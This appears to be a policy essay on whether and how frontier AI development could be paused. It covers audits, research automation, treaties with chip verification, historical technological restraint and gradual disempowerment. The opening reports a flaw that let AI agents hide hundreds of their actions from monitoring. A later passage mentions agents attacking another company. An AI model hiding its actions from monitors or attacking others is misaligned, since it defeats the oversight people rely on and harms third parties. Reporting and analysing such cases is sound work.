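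Each proposal depends on outsiders being able to check what a company does. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports independent audits but worries that a company could easily game its risk reports, and says evaluators have not had an employee's full access. Even partial access has been useful. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

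### AI research without the researchers

Companies can pause partly because their staff still do most of the work of building models, but the human share is shrinking. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The 26% figure is less reliable than it looks, because people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led.

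OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Staff at AI companies have had considerable power when they acted together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract expire, but other companies took over the work. OpenAI's staff used their power to keep the company on its existing course in November 2023, when more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. He had his job back within five days.

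Automation would weaken a refusal of this kind. Suppose AI can do a share *a* of a laboratory's research without help, and half the staff walk out. The laboratory can still do *a* + (1 − *a*)/2 of its former work. That is 50% with no automation, 63% if AI does 26% of the work, and 95% if AI does 90%. The 63% figure overstates what today's laboratories could do, because the work that Claude leads still needs supervision.

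All other work may also depend on the tasks that humans still do. If only thirty people can judge whether a new model is safe to train, their refusal might stop the whole laboratory. Like the few thousand maintenance workers in Cotra's scenario, they could organise more easily than a larger group but would also be easier to bribe. The company would have a strong incentive to automate their jobs next.

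Many employees may not want to refuse. Lotz reports that some at Anthropic expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, an idea Amodei rejects. *Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who says some people in the industry want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. According to the same post, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has called for companies to tell the government how much of their research they have automated. Such reports would at least help show how long employees were likely to keep their leverage.

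### Public pressure and government powers

Amodei's phrase "pacing the frontier" was also the title of an open letter published in July, part of a campaign by AI company employees and others for slower development. Voters seem broadly sympathetic. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if this slowed development. In a poll that year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was proven safe, or ever. Neither organization asked people how much they would give up to get such limits.

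Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed going much further than Amodei by banning superintelligence. Any such ban is difficult because regulators must recognise a forbidden system before anybody has finished building it. They would probably have to rely on indirect measures, such as how much computing was used in training or scores on particular tests.

Amodei's proposals would give regulators more to work with, but they were only an outline in early December. He wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. Some in Washington would prefer a federal law that stops states from making their own.

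The American government can act quickly when it treats a model as a security matter. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models and gave no details of its security concerns. The order restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from building better ones.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but not a fine. It may still make evaluators and auditors more common, and a later law could build on that.

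That same month the United States and China announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreed to limit AI development. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other.

The European Union has a more direct power over finished models. Since August 2026 the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. This power covers only sales within the EU, so an American company could withdraw a model from Europe and continue training its successor in Texas.

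Local and state governments have instead slowed construction by banning data centres, which has divided the unions. A pause on new grid connections, such as the one in Texas, delays data centres waiting for power but leaves existing ones running. Companies can build their next data centre in another state, or build their own gas-fired power station.

Texas has an unusually direct means of control over large new data centres. A 2025 state law requires sites that use 75 megawatts or more and connect after that year to be ready to have their power cut in a grid emergency. The law exists to protect other customers from blackouts, and operators would get their electricity back when the emergency ended. But it requires the kind of switch that a government would need to stop a data centre for another reason.

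### How a treaty would work

The most detailed plan for an international halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. It published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs and dangerous research until development could proceed safely. People could keep using existing models.

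The first step is to define which training runs are forbidden. Training a model takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* calculations, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of word fragments it learns from. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion values and 15.6 trillion fragments, this comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 38 times the limit of 10²⁴ that MIRI's draft would set. Llama 3 was trained by 2024. The draft would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision.

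Next, the coalition would count the chips. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them at a registered site. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit, while a thousand would need 29 days. Inspectors would start from the sales records of the few companies that make such chips, then check that each chip was where its owner said it was.

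Inspectors would also have to find out what the registered chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training. The owner would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the snapshots. They could check a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 10% of the chips in a data centre, a sample of 50 would miss it only 0.5% of the time. If it used 1%, they would miss it 60% of the time and would need a much larger sample.

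The last step is to punish violations. Under MIRI's draft, members could respond with trade sanctions, then sabotage, and finally military force. The harshest penalties are the least credible, since few governments would bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. The main deterrent for such a country would be that everyone else would resume AI development too.

Anthropic has suggested the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Under that 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. Inspectors can count chips much as they can count missiles. Unlike AI, though, the missiles had no paying customers who stood to lose from a ban, and neither did Sweden's planned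 bombs.

### Objections to a treaty

Hidden training is the most obvious weakness. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors lost track of one in a thousand, somebody could have 10,000, enough to reach MIRI's limit in three days. But the resulting model would be weaker than many that already exist. A run a thousand times larger, which is nearer the scale of recent leading models, would take those 10,000 chips about eight years, giving inspectors time to find the chips and employees time to report them.

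This reply depends on training methods staying the same. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, it falls a thousandfold in less than seven years, and a training run within the legal limit could then match one that today would exceed the limit a thousand times over. AI that does AI research could shorten that time.

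MIRI therefore wants to ban research on more efficient training as well. This ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a researcher can test many ideas on a few ordinary chips. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informants and surveillance of the best-known researchers. The ban would probably still slow progress, since scientists could not publish their results or openly recruit colleagues. It would also restrict what people may study, which many supporters of chip limits would find harder to accept.

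Amodei sees China as the main obstacle to a pause. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. The argument is that if only the United States stopped, China would carry on and take the lead.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions how much China would gain from an American slowdown. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. Some train their models on the output of American models, and all can copy methods that have already worked. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer for them.

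Limits on computing would reduce the Americans' lead more, though less than one might expect. If a model improves by one step each time a company uses ten times as much computing, a company that gave up half its computing would fall back by only about 0.3 of a step (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3).

These estimates suggest that a modest American slowdown would be safer than Amodei's critics on the other side suppose. They are much less reassuring about a full stop, because Chinese companies could eventually catch up. If those companies could no longer copy, they might also invest more in their own research, as Chinese toolmakers did when foreign machines became harder to get. An indefinite halt would still need China's agreement.

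Some critics fear that a treaty would concentrate power. Officials who control access to large numbers of chips could favour their own country's companies or spy on foreign ones, and established companies might welcome rules that kept newcomers out. Supporters reply that the race concentrates power too, because the first company to automate its research might leave the others behind. A ban on the largest training runs would at least apply to the leading companies as well, but preventing spying would also require strict limits on what inspectors could see and keep.

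Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI is as useful to medicine as Amodei hopes. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But there is also a risk that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive. Counting only those people, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered that risk by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about one in 1,300. Amodei and MIRI would probably both accept that a year of good safety research could lower the risk by that much. They disagree about whether a year or two would be enough, and about whether anyone could safely resume development afterwards.

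## Whether past restraint is a guide to artificial intelligence

Opponents of an AI treaty often say that nobody has ever held back a useful technology for long. Supporters cite limits on missiles, refrigerants and gene-edited babies as counterexamples. Both sides assume that past cases are a guide to AI, and a small literature examines how far that is true.

Researchers most often compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews articles that make this comparison. They often do so because of the scale of the possible harm, but they also list differences, such as AI's faster progress and the leading role of private companies. Because the early nuclear age happened only once, it is also hard to know how much of its outcome was luck.

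### Technologies that nobody built

One remedy is to collect more cases. The technology law scholar Matthijs Maas did this in his essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which warns against assuming that powerful technologies always arrive. He found delays of decades or even centuries and identified six kinds of cause for them.

| Cause of the delay | Example | Did anyone choose to hold back? |
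|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an easy improvement | The flying shuttle came to weaving in 1733, after five thousand years | No |
| Doubt about the law | England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had banned them | Only by mistake |
| Local taste | American drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine than electric ones | No, buyers preferred a rival |
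| Government policy | Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years | Yes |
| Political infighting | Rivalries delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's long-range missiles | Not as a shared decision |
| Earlier technical choices | Early funding and hardware favoured other kinds of AI over neural networks | No |

Only the Japanese example is clearly restraint. The others show that a useful technology can fail to appear, which is evidence against strong determinism. They are little help to a government that wants to stop AI, because companies are already selling it and no government can make people overlook it.

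Maas also lists abandoned projects. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, but this didn't stop the development of AI.

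The reasons behind these decisions are hard to establish. The American cloud-seeding operation in the Vietnam War stopped in July 1972, two days after the journalist Seymour Hersh described it in The New York Times and five years before the treaty against such warfare, though Maas credits treaties with ending the war's weather-control programmes. Project West Ford, which Maas also counts as restraint, was a scheme to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. The United States put the needles up in 1963, then lost interest largely because communications satellites worked better. Maas accepts that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or redundant, but thinks people stopped in a few cases out of real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion.

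His most interesting argument is that any list of past cases makes restraint look rarer than it was. People remember the weapons that somebody built and the arms-control agreements that failed, but pay little attention to proposals that nobody pursued. They also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

Suppose people seriously considered 100 technologies, built 40 and dropped 60. If historians remember all 40 but only 10 of the rest, people seem to have dropped 10 out of 50, or 20%, when they dropped 60%. But if 50 of the 60 would never have worked or paid for themselves, people refused 10 of the 50 worthwhile technologies, which is again 20%. Maas is probably right that the record leaves out many decisions to stop. It is less likely to leave out decisions to give up something as profitable as AI, because those who lost out would have complained.

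Maas doesn't conclude that a halt is likely. He thinks restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing during that time, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged these features weak or absent in AI. AI has since become much more profitable, but local bans on data centres suggest that public dislike has grown too.

### Temptations that somebody resisted

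The research group AI Impacts applies a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases in which an actor could have gained a great deal from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. In the ten-actor example, this would mean giving up a net gain of 2 to spare each of the other nine a loss of 1. Self-interest alone would never lead an actor to do that, so one good case is stronger evidence of restraint than several cancelled aircraft.

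Much of the usual evidence fails this test, since American cuts in CFCs and Sweden's decision not to build a nuclear bomb both partly served each country's own interests. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, introduces three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. Such trials might have sped up the testing of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, but the first one using the virus began only in 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

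Reflective particles in the stratosphere could cool the planet, a benefit that AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried this form of geoengineering at scale. However, most of the benefit would go to countries other than the one that paid for the particles, so a government gives up less by abstaining than these figures suggest. An AI company keeps what its customers pay, so the restraint shown on geoengineering may not carry over to AI.

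### Protest and the choice of comparison

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, is more pessimistic than Maas. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he classes AI, like electricity and the printing press, as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy and leads to many further inventions. The Ottoman Empire did without its own printing press until 1727, and imperial China refused British manufactures, but both eventually gave in. Suleyman expects AI to spread in the same way.

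Many earlier technologies are a poor comparison for judging whether anyone could stop AI, because individual inventors such as Johannes Gutenberg and Carl Benz developed them, and no government could have bargained with every inventor. A handful of very large companies build the leading AI models, spurred on by competition between the United States and China. In this respect AI is more like fossil fuels, nuclear power or genetically modified crops, which also had rich companies or governments behind them, and protesters had some success against all three.

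Protest movements had some success against nuclear weapons. In Soviet Kazakhstan, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, and the test site closed in 1991. In the United States, the Nuclear Freeze campaign collected several million signatures in the early 1980s. President Reagan at first suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, but he later told the protesters he was on their side. In 1987 he signed the missile treaty that Anthropic has suggested as a model.

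Genetically modified crops are probably the closest match to AI, because companies expected large profits and no disaster had turned the public against the product. European governments still stopped approving new crops by 1999, after a few years of protest and hostile news coverage. European farmers plant almost none today, though they feed their animals imported soya that is mostly genetically modified. A country would be in a similar position if it banned the training of AI models while its companies rented foreign ones.

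Universities yield to outside pressure more easily than companies do. In 2021, Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight in northern Sweden to test equipment for a geoengineering experiment. The flight would have released no particles, but the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups objected, and within weeks an advisory committee put it on hold. Harvard later dropped the project. Similar pressure on AI might have worked better in the early 2010s than it would now, because universities did more of the leading research then.

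It is hard to say how much protest contributed to any of these results. Scientists cancelled SPICE, a British geoengineering trial, in 2012 after a campaign against it, but the lead scientist said the reason was a conflict of interest over a patent. Boycotts of spray cans helped bring about the first CFC bans, but so did the scientific evidence. Anyone who chooses protest movements to study because they seem to have succeeded will also overestimate how often protest works.

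Suleyman's comparison is still useful for judging how badly rivals would want to resume. Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change warfare more profoundly than narrower inventions such as the aircraft carrier, and that these changes are broad but slow to arrive. If AI follows the same pattern, a permanent halt would be very hard to maintain, but a country could pause for a year or two with little military disadvantage.

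### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Maas's table of delays includes Japan's turn away from guns, the most famous case of a state giving up a decisive weapon. The American writer Noel Perrin popularised the case in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, Japanese smiths soon copied them, and by the end of the century armies were using thousands of them. In Perrin's account, the Tokugawa rulers then reversed this by controlling the gunsmiths. From 1607 they gathered the leading smiths in Nagahama, required official permission for every order, and approved fewer and fewer. Some smiths returned to making swords.

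The Tokugawa never abolished guns, so this is a weaker example of control through skilled workers than it first appears. Samurai continued to practise gunnery, and local lords kept guns in their armouries. David Howell and other historians have found that guns were common in farming villages, where people used them against the boar and deer that ate their crops. In 1687 the government tried to register and restrict these guns, which it would have had little reason to do if the ban had worked.

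Japan's restraint consisted mostly of not using guns in war and not improving them, and it had few wars to fight. After 1638 the country was largely at peace for more than two centuries, and its rulers kept most foreigners out. When American warships arrived in 1853, the government and its domestic rivals hurried to acquire modern weapons. Control over gunsmiths may have helped to keep the peace, but the lack of enemies probably did more to make that control bearable. Butler's Erewhon has the same advantage because mountains isolate it.

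### Competition between states

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a general explanation for this pattern in 2015. He argued that military and economic competition limits which technologies a society can refuse. Societies that adopt powerful technologies grow richer and stronger, and others must copy them or fall behind. People may have plenty of choice within one country or decade, but over centuries and across the world, technology seems to develop regardless of what they choose. Butler's third premise makes much the same claim about people who neglect their machines.

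A country that refuses a technology falls behind its competitors faster when the technology gives them a larger advantage. Suppose two countries start equally rich and the one that refuses grows by 2% a year. If the other grows by 3%, it will take 71 years to become twice as rich as the first. If the technology raises its growth to 12%, it will take about seven. The first country could sustain its refusal for a lifetime if its rival grew by 3%, but might abandon it within two elections if its rival grew by 12%.

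Some evidence suggests that competition has this effect. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* covers roughly two centuries and finds that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, which increases competition. They argue that leaders promote new technology to avoid attack or coercion. This supports Dafoe's argument about the pace of adoption in general, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country can refuse one particular technology.

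Most cases of restraint fit Dafoe's argument. CFCs offered no military advantage, Sweden could hope for American protection, and Tokugawa Japan had no serious enemy. Germany's rejection of nuclear power and Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops are better counterexamples, because both cost money while competitors kept using the technologies. But those costs were small relative to their economies. Dafoe's argument also doesn't specify how soon a society must give in, so it is compatible with almost any temporary refusal. It is therefore little help in judging what governments could do over ten years, which may be long enough for safety research.

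Rivals can also agree to suspend the competition. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a game between two countries to argue that mutual restraint can last only while each has time to respond to secret development by the other. Suppose each country needs six months to detect cheating and another six to restart its own programme. The agreement can hold if a cheat needs 18 months to gain a decisive lead. If better methods cut this to nine months, neither country can safely rely on the agreement, even if both still want to.

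### Gradual disempowerment

Competition may also change how governments treat their own people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states and markets serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, resign or refuse to fire on a crowd. These pressures work even where elections are absent or meaningless.

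As AI takes over people's work, governments depend less on their citizens. This can happen without any AI rebelling, through decisions that may each be sensible, such as a company replacing staff because AI is cheaper or a ministry doing so because AI is quicker. But a government that raises its money from a few AI companies and keeps order with machines has less reason to care what its citizens want, so people could keep the vote and still change very little with it.

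Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to spread to others. People who earn less can spend less on influencing politics, and a government that needs them less may do less to protect their incomes. Culture could also change if AI produces most of what people read and watch. Ideas that made people unproductive used to harm the societies that held them, but they would do less harm if those societies no longer depended on human work.

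The nearest existing test comes from rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their people. Several Gulf monarchies give citizens generous benefits but little say in government, much as Butler's machines would treat humans. Evidence on whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that it tends to, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over time, found no such effect in 2011. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Even the richest oil states need human soldiers and police, so none of them shows how a government would act if it didn't need people.

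*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either require AI that doesn't do what its owners want or describe a few people gaining power over the rest. If AI obeys its owners, the public could own shares in it or tax it. Kulveit replied that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, so people who live on shares would rely on the state more than workers do. Unlike most pensioners, workers who lose their savings can earn more.

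He also doubted that formal control would continue to mean real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. This example illustrates well how power can become a formality, but it is a poor example of losing power without noticing. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed in struggles with Parliament, and later kings knew this when they gave up their remaining powers.

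### Resistance and reversal

That history is closer to what Jedlička expects. He mainly objects that gradual scenarios include only feedbacks that make matters worse, and omit those in which a loss provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. He thinks people who lose their work or independence are likely to organise, and that those who depend on AI companies for their living would organise in opposition. The outcome would also vary by place, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese state controls companies more tightly.

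Jedlička also argues that the reaction could come before the technology. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, even if it is sound. Similarly, a widely believed forecast of powerful AI could provoke laws or unrest that prevent it. He sees early signs in the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won limits on the use of AI. He also notes that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than workers threatened in the past.

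Kulveit and colleagues briefly considered unrest, and they think protest may stop working for the same reason that people lose influence in general. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and a revolution often succeeds when soldiers change sides. Jedlička's precedents, from the Luddites to the labour movement, all come from societies that depended on human work. Even then, the croppers of Yorkshire lost their leverage once shearing frames could do their work.

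Much therefore depends on timing. Suppose 2% of workers are ready to strike against AI and their share doubles every two years, while the share of work that needs people falls by ten percentage points a year. After six years, 16% of workers would strike, but only 40% of the work would need people, so the strike would withhold about 6% of all work. After eight years, twice as many workers would strike, but they would still withhold only about 6%. If the share of workers ready to strike doubled every year instead, a strike after five years could withhold 32%.

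The events of 2026 give Jedlička some support. OpenAI paused work after its agents attacked another company, and hundreds of local governments blocked data centres. But accidents and building sites are easy to notice. If ministers or employers slowly come to need people less, there might be no event that is as easy to notice, although job losses could provide several.

### What each side would have to show

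Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that institutions stay responsive because they depend on people. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* suggests that institutions may already serve people less well than Kulveit and colleagues assume. Researchers could test the theory by finding places where AI reduces a government's need for workers or their taxes, then checking whether that government is less responsive to them than similar governments are. In the United States, income and payroll taxes on individuals bring in around four fifths of federal revenue, so a large shift away from taxing pay would be easy to detect.

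They would also have to show that the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and never again having a realistic means of restoring it. A society that had automated its government but could still staff one with people would meet only the first part of this definition.

Jedlička's account has a different problem, in that almost any future would fit it. He allows that unrest might arrive after years or decades, and that it could stop AI, fail, or strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it. He admits he has not specified when each mechanism would prevail. To make his case testable, he would need to say how much opposition a given level of job loss produces, and under what conditions opposition changes what companies build.

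Opposition to AI mostly affects governments' willingness to restrain it, while dependence on AI affects their ability to do so. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats that ability as worth protecting in its own right. It asks whether major governments could still restrict further development sufficiently if they came to see it as unacceptably dangerous. The regime it considers would monitor AI chips much as MIRI's draft treaty would. A government could start on this monitoring before deciding who is right about gradual disempowerment, but it would have to persuade companies to accept inspections while it was still undecided.
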